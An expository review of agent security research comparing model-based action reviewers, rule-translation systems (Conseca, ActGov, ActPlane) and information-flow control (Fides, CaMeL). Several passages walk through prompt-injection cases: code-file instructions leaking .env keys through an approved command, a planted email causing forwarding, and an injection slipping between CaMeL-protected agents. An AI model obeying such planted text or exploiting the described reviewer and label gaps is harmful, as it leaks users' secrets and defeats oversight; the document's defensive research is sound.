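A reviewer that understands the request well may still not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, the normal way to do this. A file called the Makefile defines what `clean` means, so the command deletes only the build files in one project but also deletes the source code in another.

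A reviewer that hasn't seen the Makefile can't tell these two cases apart. To measure the problem, the researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so this figure doesn't measure Anthropic's usual setup. But a better reviewer would have the same difficulty whenever its input lacked the decisive fact.

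Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a container without network access and records what the command changes. A reviewing model then compares those changes with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the earlier state if it doesn't. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer inside Claude Code, with the same two models, harm fell to 6.9%.

A further test, outside Claude Code, shows why observing the effects matters. When a model had to predict them from the command and the files it referred to, harm was low, at 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so it was cautious but poor at telling harmful cases from safe ones. With observed effects, harm was higher, at 7.8%, but the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

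A trial run may not predict what a tool will do later, because the tool may behave differently the second time or detect that it is in a test. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't take back a message, so its container has to block outside connections. For the email to Alice, Caper could report that the mail tool had read a password file, but the email would have to be sent after approval.

### A reference monitor without a specification

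*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a model as the permission check at all. It calls such models "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". No formal specification states which actions the model should allow after which events, so nobody can prove that it enforces the intended policy. An attacker may also find text that exploits a gap in the model's reasoning.

The objection is correct by Anderson's standard, because auto mode doesn't review every action and a language model is too large to verify. Auto mode's prose rules are a kind of specification, but they leave the model to decide what counts as specific consent.

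The requirement that the check be tamper-proof is harder to assess. Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't add exceptions to the rules. Removing tool results from the reviewer's input also keeps out a lot of hostile text. But the reviewer still reads commands written by the agent, as well as `CLAUDE.md`, which may come from whoever wrote the project.

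In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." He accepts that inferred intent can inform a judgement about risk, but wants enforcement in the harness and the network. Willison took a similar position when auto mode launched. He distrusted AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature", and wanted a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections with fixed rules.

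Anthropic replies that the reviewer should be compared with the person it replaces, who clicks through prompts. A human approver also has no formal specification and can fall for misleading text. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

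Willison partly accepted this reply in August, agreeing that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

Some independent evidence suggests that people do better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The reported counts and differences imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the seven, a model that reviewed each action blocked about 54%, and people who set standing rules in advance blocked about 40%.

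The first two figures are too close to show that either method was better. But the participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they answered only 18 prompts and the actions involved familiar things such as payments and email. The case for replacing human approval is therefore strongest for long coding sessions full of shell commands, while a person may do just as well when the decisions are few and easy to understand.

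The reply also doesn't justify removing the other controls. A model that approves actions is no more a substitute for a sandbox than a human approver was. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself supports using models for judgement as long as independent mechanisms enforce the limits.

OpenAI's Codex uses this arrangement in its Auto-review mode. Commands inside the sandbox run without review, and a second agent judges requests to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven.

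In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and shouldn't count as a security guarantee. Once the reviewer wrongly lets a command run outside the sandbox, the sandbox no longer limits the damage. The reviewer also does not detect harm done inside the sandbox.

When a command needs the network, Claude Code can keep the sandbox in place after approval. Claude lists the hosts that the command needs, and the reviewer judges them together with the command. If the reviewer approves, Claude Code opens access to those hosts for that command alone and checks every connection against the list. The reviewer can still approve the wrong host, but the command can't use that approval to reach hosts that aren't on the list.

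## Turning requests and written instructions into fixed rules

Auto mode consults a model for each action that needs review. Another way to use the user's intent is to have a model read the request once, before the agent starts, and write a rule that ordinary code then applies to every tool call. The same call always gets the same answer, text that the agent reads later can't change the rule, and a person can inspect the rule before anything happens. But the model has to decide what to allow before the agent has found anything out. Progent reduced this problem by revising its rules during the task, but hostile tool results could then influence them.

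### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) takes this approach with a system called Conseca. Its rule-writing model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. The prototype managed files and email, and its trusted context included the user's name, the date, email addresses and the names of files and folders. It left out the contents of messages and files, where an attacker could hide instructions.

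For each operation a tool offers, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, writes a pattern that the arguments must match, and gives a reason in plain English. Code then checks every proposed command against the patterns. If it rejects a command, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work email and respond to anything urgent. The policy bans deleting mail and allows sending it under three conditions:

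- The sender matches `alice`.
- The recipient's address contains `@work.com`.
- The subject contains "urgent".

Alice asked for replies to urgent messages, but this rule checks for a word in the subject of the reply. The agent could satisfy it by adding "urgent" to any subject line, and the rule would block a reply titled "Re: server down". In its explanation, the model also limits recipients to the list of work addresses, but the pattern it wrote is less strict. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to catch such mismatches.

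They tested the prototype on 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Allow no changes | 0 |

In another test of Conseca, a planted email told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed list of permissions can't make that distinction, because the forwarding command is the same in both cases. The test used only one planted message and an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it shows that the idea can work but not how reliably.

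Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict actions that depend on data it doesn't trust. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the rule-writing model can't list the necessary actions without reading the email. The request to send Alice the approved summary has the same problem. The model can find the drafts' names, but the approval may be recorded only in a message. The model would then have to allow every draft, guess which one was approved, or ask the user.

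*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that the design assumes that the model writing the rules is safe. It adds that an agent influenced by an attacker could infer what the policy probably allows and combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful result. Conseca has no defence against this because it checks each action separately.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, now has a setting called `enableConseca`, which was off by default in August 2026. According to the documentation, it uses a model to "dynamically generate and enforce security policies". That wording leaves open whether ordinary code still makes the final decision, as it did in the prototype.

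### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, distinguish three meanings of "user intent". Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it. Inferred intent is a classifier's interpretation of the request. Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the application's standing permissions allow. What the user privately had in mind is outside the system.

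Their system turns a request into an "intent certificate", a short-lived record that the server keeps. It lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reading, creating or exporting, and limits the resources and effects. It also includes a confidence score and an expiry time. The server derives the certificate only from the user's authenticated message and trusted details about the request, so an instruction inside an attachment can't add a permission.

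Suppose the user asks for a new entry of 23.50 dated yesterday. The certificate would allow one draft entry with that date and roughly that amount. The server hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then compares each proposed call with the limits. It would reject an entry for 2,350. If the request is vague or risky, the server asks a question, creates a draft or asks for confirmation before anything takes effect.

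A call can proceed only if the standing permissions and the certificate both allow it, so even a badly wrong certificate can't give the agent more access than the application already had. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate must be at least as strict as the request, the system's estimate of each call's effects must cover everything the call does, and every call must pass through the check.

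When Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves for 176 scripted cases, the system accepted no call that went beyond the request and left no unjustified high-risk tool visible. Models were much worse at writing certificates. Three open-weight models identified the right kind of action for 73% to 85% of requests, but the right limits on resources for only 18% to 58%. For example, a model can recognise that a user wants to create something but omit the amount.

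The researchers then had the same models write certificates and propose actions in a working system. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond what the user had asked for. In 24, the agent inflated the amount of a new entry, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description steered the agent.

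None of the 40 drafts took effect. This is weak evidence for the certificates, because nothing unsafe took effect in the scripted cases without certificates either, and the system completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review. It produced a usable draft in 36 of them. A reviewer would have to distinguish those drafts from the unsafe ones, which brings back approval fatigue.

Zhu and Wang also rescored the trials with stricter requirements for the limits in a certificate. This eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but reduced the number of usable drafts from 36 to 15. They designed the requirements after examining these failures, so the requirements would probably work less well on new cases.

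### ActGov

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes most of the rules before deployment, when there is time to check them. The model receives the tools' specifications, along with records of legitimate tasks and successful attacks. The legitimate tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing ones. After several rounds of revision, administrators review the rules and freeze them.

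The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each proposed action. Code computes some of these facts, such as whether the task's permissions include the tool. Others, such as whether an argument came from the user or an untrusted source, depend on understanding text. For those, a model chooses from a short list of possible answers, and code applies the rules to the model's answer.

Some rules limit a task to the tools and resources it needs. Others, such as a ban on sending data out in response to injected text, apply to every task. A third group requires an extra step in doubtful cases, such as getting the user's approval when the target of an action is uncertain.

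Since there are finitely many facts and answers, a solver can search every combination for a mistake. For each safety requirement, it looks for a record *r* and a decision *v* such that:

> *r* is a possible record, the rules give *r* the decision *v*, and *v* violates the requirement.

If the solver finds such a case, the model has to revise the rules. If none exists, the rules meet the requirement for every record they can receive, but the records themselves may be false. If the model records that the user chose Bob's address when it came from a web page, a verified rule may let the message through. The solver also can't detect a missing requirement.

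Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which legitimate tasks can include instructions from third parties. These are the results for agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro, with task completion measured in the absence of attacks:

| Defence | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded |
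|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| ActGov, rules from the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

ActGov did far better than Progent on AgentDyn, but the agent completed more tasks with Progent on AgentDojo. With three other models, attacks against ActGov also succeeded no more than 0.7% of the time.

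The last row shows how closely the rules fit the tasks they came from. On the other benchmark, they still stopped every attack but also blocked most of the legitimate work. Blocking legitimate work is safer than allowing an attack, but a general-purpose assistant often gets unfamiliar tasks.

The main results also depended on people reviewing the rules that GPT-5.5 proposed over ten rounds. In a fully automatic version with fewer rounds and examples, the agent completed 28% to 53% of AgentDyn tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules. Attack success rates stayed at or below 0.7%, so weaker rule-writing mainly reduced how many tasks the agent completed.

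### Why no program can check the translation

In each of these systems, code enforces the rules reliably. The errors arise earlier, when a model turns language into a pattern, a limit or a recorded fact. The code then repeats the error every time it applies the rule.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a translation as correct if the original text and the formal policy allow the same actions in every situation the system can reach. The paper calls this "mutual entailment" and concludes that nobody can check it directly, because natural language is ambiguous. Any automatic check has to interpret the text and may misinterpret it.

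Suppose a model translates "Send the approved summary to Alice" into a rule that allows version 3 to go to `alice@example.com`. To check this rule against the request, a program would need to know what the request permits in other situations. The wording doesn't settle what is allowed if the manager approves version 4 before the message goes out, or if Alice is on leave and an assistant is reading her mail.

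A program could check the rule against a list of the right answers for every situation, but that list would itself be a formal policy, and someone would still need to determine whether it matches the request. Zhou and Zhang's preservation condition doesn't help here, because it applies only once a formal policy exists.

A solver can still find contradictions between rules or detect when a revision adds permissions, and test cases can expose a rule that blocks ordinary work. People can also read a rule before it takes effect, though many users would struggle to understand Conseca's patterns.

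*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides the remaining work into three research problems. The first is to define words such as "sensitive" using facts the system has. The second is to find restricted forms of language and policy that would make a probabilistic check more reliable. The third is to limit how far a generated policy can differ from its source, and to update the policy as the task changes. ActGov's fixed set of facts partly addresses the first problem, but someone still has to choose the facts and a model has to fill in some of them.

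The paper still favors translating the text into fixed rules over letting the model enforce it. That seems right when the important facts are available at the start. People can see a mistaken rule, and one correction applies to all later actions. When the important facts emerge during the task, a fixed rule has to be either too broad or too strict, so a reviewer that examines each action has an advantage.

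### What developers write in instruction files

The standing instructions in files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` need translating too. To find out what it would take to enforce them, Zheng and colleagues collected these files from 64 popular GitHub repositories on May 23, 2026, and divided them into 2,116 statements. They classified 1,361 (64%) as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest describe the project.

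| What the policy concerns | Share of policies | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes | The agent's messages |
| File contents | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` in code | The text of the files |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch | A command, file access or connection |
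| Several system events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing | A record of earlier events |

Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. The researchers also favoured recent AI-agent projects, whose developers may write more detailed instructions than most.

Of the 83% of policies that concern file contents or system events, termed "system-observable" in the study, only 26.4% can be enforced as written. Another 64.2% require facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests. The remaining 9.4%, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval, depend on the current task.

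A kernel check like theirs could enforce at most the 45% of policies that concern one or more system events. Most of these leave out a command or path that a rule needs. The study's figures imply that only about 80 of them, or 6% of all 1,361 policies, include every necessary detail. Some of those may still be harder to enforce than they look. For example, a rule that matches the word "main" in the command would miss a plain `git push`, which uploads the current branch without naming it.

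A check on tool calls can enforce many of the same policies when the agent acts directly. It could also enforce some of the policies about file contents, because a call to an editing tool contains the new text. A linter, which inspects finished source code, suits those policies better because it also covers text that scripts write.

Neither kind of check can enforce the 17% of policies that concern only reasoning, communication or style, because breaking them has no effect on the system. A model or a person has to read what the agent writes. Checking the policies that depend on the current task also requires information from the conversation, even when the action is a single command.

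### ActPlane: the agent writes, the kernel enforces

Zheng and colleagues designed ActPlane for policies that depend on facts about the project. An agent working on a project has usually read its files and worked out how to run its tests, so ActPlane lets the agent write the concrete rule. A component in the kernel then enforces the rule on the agent and all the programs it starts.

Letting an agent write its own restrictions sounds unsafe, and it would be if the agent could also relax the restrictions that others had set. ActPlane gives each group of processes a policy made up of what it inherits and what it adds:

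> policy(child) = policy(parent) + the child's own rules

An agent can add rules for itself or a subagent, but it can't remove, disable or weaken an inherited rule. The kernel component checks each addition and stops the agent from widening an exception in an inherited rule. For example, if the rule forbids publishing unless an approved program has run, the agent can't declare another program approved.

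Any rule loaded before the agent starts counts as inherited, whoever wrote it. If a prompt injection later takes control of the agent, the worst it can do to the policy is leave the agent without useful rules of its own. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim a safety guarantee only for inherited rules, and describe the agent's own rules as an aid for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

One policy in the study requires the agent to run the tests before committing, which means recording a set of changes in git. For a Python project whose tests run with a program called `pytest`, a rule in ActPlane's language could look like this:

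```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
         since write "src/**"
  because "Run the tests again, then commit."
```

The `source` line marks the agent's process, and the programs it starts inherit the mark. `exits 0` means that the test program finished and reported success. `since write` makes an earlier success expire when any file under `src` changes. In a typical session, the rule would work as follows:

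1. The agent edits `src/mail.py`. Any earlier test result no longer counts.
2. The agent tries to commit. ActPlane kills the `git` process and gives the agent the message in the last line of the rule.
3. The agent runs `pytest`, and one test fails. The program doesn't exit with 0, so committing is still forbidden.
4. The agent corrects the file and runs `pytest` again. This time every test passes, and the agent can commit.
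5. If the agent edits the file again after the tests pass, it has to run them again before committing.

A pattern that matches `git commit` can't enforce this policy, because the same command is forbidden in step 2 and allowed in step 4. ActPlane can distinguish the two cases because it records what happened between them.

But the rule is still an imperfect translation. If the agent runs only one test and it passes, `pytest` exits with 0, even though the developer wanted all the tests run. The researchers' version, for a Go project, has the same gap. The agent gets a message to test the whole project, but successfully testing one part satisfies the rule's condition. A change outside the named files also doesn't make the test result expire.

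### How well ActPlane worked

The study found 607 policies that concern system events. GPT-5.5 turned all of them into rules that ActPlane could load, at an average cost of about three cents each, but a rule that loads can still be wrong. About two thirds of the clauses in these rules notify the agent without stopping the action.

To measure the effect on agents, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 policies and created five short work sessions for each, two that complied with the policy and three that violated it. They counted a violation as resolved if the agent learned of it and moved towards compliance.

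| Check | Violations resolved, out of 114 | Wrong interventions, out of 76 compliant sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Patterns for tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The researchers report that ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the four checks they compared it with. The 3.2 figure is relative to a version of ActPlane without explanations. Compared with the other three checks, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many.

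The version without explanations detected about as many violations as the full one, but the agent usually didn't work out how to comply when it was only given a refusal. The explanations therefore account for much of the improvement. The full version also made more wrong interventions.

Most of the remaining errors came from translating instructions into rules. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrong interventions, and rules that were too narrow missed violations. When the rule-writing model received evidence of the 28 failures and revised its rules once, ActPlane caught 26 of them on a rerun. This shows that people or models can repair the rules after a failure, but the rerun used the same cases.

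ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. It slowed a Linux kernel build, which starts many processes and opens many files, by 6.5% with 32 rules and by up to 8.4% with 100. No rule was triggered during these measurements.

The last test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that involve something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping system settings. A model read each task's description and wrote rules before the agent started, so the agent could not weaken them. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

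This test was easier than protecting an agent from prompt injection, because the tasks themselves called for something unsafe and the rule-writing model could often find the relevant files or commands in the task description. A hostile instruction on a web page would reach the agent only after the model had written the rules.

In the 28 tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message, a file's contents or a separate service, such as a database. ActPlane doesn't inspect text, and its hooks didn't cover what happened inside those services.

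As with patterns for shell commands, a rule that names one program misses others that have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that names `git` would miss a custom git client, even though the kernel would still record the client's file and network operations. The developer could instead forbid every program from writing to the folder where git stores a project's history. But git also writes there when it downloads other people's changes or prepares files for a commit, so that rule would stop much of the agent's ordinary work.

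## Rules about sequences and about where data came from

Like the rule about testing before committing, many security rules depend on what the agent has already done, because an agent can reach a forbidden outcome through steps that are each allowed.

### Allowed steps, forbidden outcomes

Suppose a project keeps its passwords in a file called `.env`. The agent is allowed to read the file, because the program it is testing needs the passwords, and to connect to the internet to download packages. The developer only wants to stop it from reading the passwords and then sending them out. A rule that looks at each connection separately can't express this, because the system call and the tool call can be the same whether or not the agent has read the file. Each step also fits the user's request to get the program running.

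The flaw in Claude Code's list of safe commands allowed such a sequence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read keys from `.env` and leak them through an approved network command. Anthropic could remove that command from the list, but a coding agent needs some commands that use the network.

Zhou and Zhang give an example that doesn't involve a data leak. A user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and either purchase would have been fine alone, but the user ends up with two items.

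A check can enforce both rules if it uses the history as well as the latest action. For the passwords, it has to remember only one fact:

```
.env not yet read:   read .env  -> allow, and remember it
.env not yet read:   connect    -> allow
.env already read:   connect    -> refuse
```

### What a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such checks in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break the policy. It can remember everything it has observed, but it doesn't analyse the program in advance. Let *P* be the set of runs that the policy permits. Schneider showed that if such a monitor can enforce the policy, then:

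> For every run σ that is not in *P*, some finite beginning of σ has no continuation in *P*.

Computer scientists call a policy a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can put it right. "Never connect after reading `.env`" is a safety property, because the agent violates it at the moment it makes the forbidden connection. "Buy at most one item" is another.

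"Eventually delete all temporary copies" is not a safety property, because an agent that has kept the copies for a year may still delete them tomorrow. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it by stopping the agent, since a stopped agent deletes nothing. Schneider's condition is therefore necessary for this kind of enforcement but not sufficient.

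A rule that nothing Bob receives may depend on the salary list fails for another reason: a monitor observes only the run that happened. Suppose the agent writes to him, "No change this quarter." Whether this reveals anything about salaries depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different. The monitor can enforce a substitute, such as "nothing copied or derived from the salary list goes to Bob", if something tracks which data came from the list.

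### Labels, propagation and release

Information-flow control does this by labelling data according to its source and restricting where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called Fides. Suppose the user, the manager and Alice may all read the quarterly summary, but only the user and the manager may read the salary list. A system like Fides would handle the message to Alice as follows:

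1. **Labelling.** When a tool returns a file, trusted code around the tool attaches a list of permitted readers. It also marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it.
2. **Propagation.** If the agent combines data *x* and *y* into a draft *z*, only people who may read both may read the draft: readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*). A draft that uses the summary and the salary list is for the user and the manager only. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
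3. **Check at release.** Before sending data *d* to recipients *R*, the system checks that *R* ⊆ readers(*d*). Alice isn't on the draft's list, so the system refuses to send it.
4. **Authorised exceptions.** Declassification permits a particular release of restricted data. Endorsement lets the system treat particular untrusted data as trusted.

This catches the variant where the recipient and the attachment are right but the body contains salary figures. For an action such as a payment, Fides can also require that the agent's context contained no untrusted data when it decided on the action.

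*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how endorsement can save effort. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the user has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it also endorses any instruction hidden in it. The paper leaves out declassification because whether releasing data is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

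For tools that send data out, their policy accepts either a permitted recipient or a decision made in a trusted context. The draft with the salaries could therefore go to Alice as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted, because the policy treats such a release as deliberate. This protects against prompt injection, the threat they consider, but not against a mistake by the model. A developer worried about mistakes should require a permitted recipient every time.

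Fides also doesn't cover information that the agent reveals by its choice of action. If the agent writes to Bob only when salaries exceed the budget, Bob can infer from any message that they do. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this would essentially mean banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets.

### When every output inherits every label

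In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow which variables contribute to a result. A language model processes everything in its context together, and nobody can yet reliably determine which parts influenced a given output. It is safest to assume that all of them did, so the output inherits every label in the context. After a few steps, almost everything the agent produces may be labeled untrusted and restricted. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion.

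This can block much of an agent's work. When Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no attacks, adding labels and policy checks to a basic agent cut the share of completed tasks from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. Only travel tasks avoided such a large drop, because most of their tools were allowed to run on untrusted data.

One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans and calls tools. In the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a second model reads that text but can't call tools.

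In CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, a planning model writes Python code from the user's request. An interpreter runs the code, tracks how values depend on each other and checks the policy before each tool call. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's values carry a record of their origin and permitted recipients, which can express more than an ordering of labels. But each tool needs its own policy, so the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

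Fides lets the planner decide step by step. It replaces untrusted results with variable names, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the planner opens a variable, the planner's context becomes untrusted. Instead, the planner can have the second model answer a question by choosing from a fixed list. For Alice's summary, the question could be whether the manager's email approves version 2, version 3 or neither. The answer would supply the fact Conseca couldn't get without reading mail, and a hostile email couldn't use it to pass a new instruction to the planner.

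The email could still lead to the wrong answer. Zhou and Zhang point out that a yes or no on whether a draft is approved carries very little information but may determine whether confidential data leaves the organisation. The system also needs to check that the approval came from someone entitled to give it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the dual pattern by letting the second model call tools too. It uses labels to restrict which calls that model can make after reading untrusted data.

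Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels from the others, as *Sightline* (2026) does for tool calls. In a test on recorded turns of an agent under attack, none of 34 attack calls passed a Fides-style policy. That is encouraging, but a sample this small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Because an estimate can remove labels, the policy's guarantee depends on the estimate being accurate.

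*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three research directions along these lines. A label could record how much information an output carries about a source, rather than just whether it carries any. Researchers could remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change. They could also study the model's internal workings closely enough to build a simpler program that stands in for the model, then track labels through that program.

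Developers can also arrange agents so that labels spread less. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated different arrangements, without a language model, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share of restricted calls was about five percentage points higher when five agents exchanged data through a coordinator than when they exchanged it directly. Using more agents reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents also reduced the spread. Restrictions still spread in the best arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need declassification too.

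### What carries the label, and where it is lost

A tracker can follow data between tool calls, as CaMeL and Fides do, or between processes and files in the kernel.

| Tracking | What carries the label | Where the label is lost or too coarse |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Values in the planner's program | Programs started by a tool; instructions passed to another agent |
| Fides | Messages, tool results and variables | Programs started by a tool |
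| Kernel | Processes, files and network endpoints | Inside remote services; data mixed within one process |

ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, tracks labels in the kernel. A process that reads `.env` takes on the file's label and passes it to the files it writes. A rule can then block the process's outside connections even if a script did the reading, whereas Fides would miss that read.

But the kernel can't tell apart pieces of data inside a process. Once a program has read both `.env` and a public file, everything it sends carries the label. If the harness reads `.env` with its own file tool, a ban on labelled connections would cut the agent off from a remotely hosted model unless the developer made an exception. Fides can distinguish two emails that the same harness holds in memory, so the two kinds of tracking complement each other.

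Labels can also disappear when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the database held a hidden instruction to email the data elsewhere. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the text as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user and sent the extra email.

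The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is tiny on this benchmark, but an attacker who knows about the gap in per-agent CaMeL can target it. The tests used no rules about who may receive which data, so the results cover only whether injected text could change the agents' plans.

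### Tasks completed and cost

In their 2025 tests of Fides with policy checks, Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks after correcting cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. But they had marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. In a real deployment, someone would have to choose the labels without knowing the attacks.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Fides again in 2026 and measured how often it needed a person. They also tested Prudentia, which keeps Fides's enforcement but tells the planner about the labels and policies and lets it ask for endorsement. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5 and no attacks:

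| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and checks only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, a planner that knew the rules could usually find a way to comply with them. But with the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for Fides.

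The figures in the column for unlimited approvals depend on people approving legitimate actions and refusing injected ones. In Anthropic's August tests, people approved most of the dangerous commands, so it is hard to rely on them to do this. The figures without approvals are a better guide to what an agent can do safely.

Kolluri and colleagues give monetary costs only for GPT-4o. Fides averaged 1.5 to 3.3 cents per task, depending on the type of task, which was 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as labels and checks alone. Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents. Both make extra model calls, and the researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost. A few cents is little compared with the cost of a person's time, but the increase would matter to a company running millions of tasks.

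Recent evidence on how CaMeL affects task completion is less detailed. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that multi-CaMeL reduces task success, but only modestly with the strongest of their five models. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences such as CaMeL and Fides reduced task completion by up to 30% in earlier AgentDojo tests. They consider that comparison unfair because the protected agents got no approvals, while the unprotected ones could act as if a person had approved everything.

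*APPA* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a less favourable result for Fides. Under one of the paper's two sets of prompts, called "chaos", APPA completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, while one configuration of Fides completed 35.8% to 45.0%. The paper warns that its comparison applies only to the configurations tested. This configuration of Fides did not check the path from the agent's stored memory to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks through memory succeeded. Costa and colleagues had treated replies to the user as harmless, which is reasonable for stopping bad tool calls but not for stopping false answers.

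### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Cursor. Its table marks which security principles each attack violated:

| Principle | Attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |

The paper's case descriptions don't quite match its table. They also list least privilege for an attack on ChatGPT's memory and complete mediation for an attack on Cursor, which would make the last two counts seven and four.

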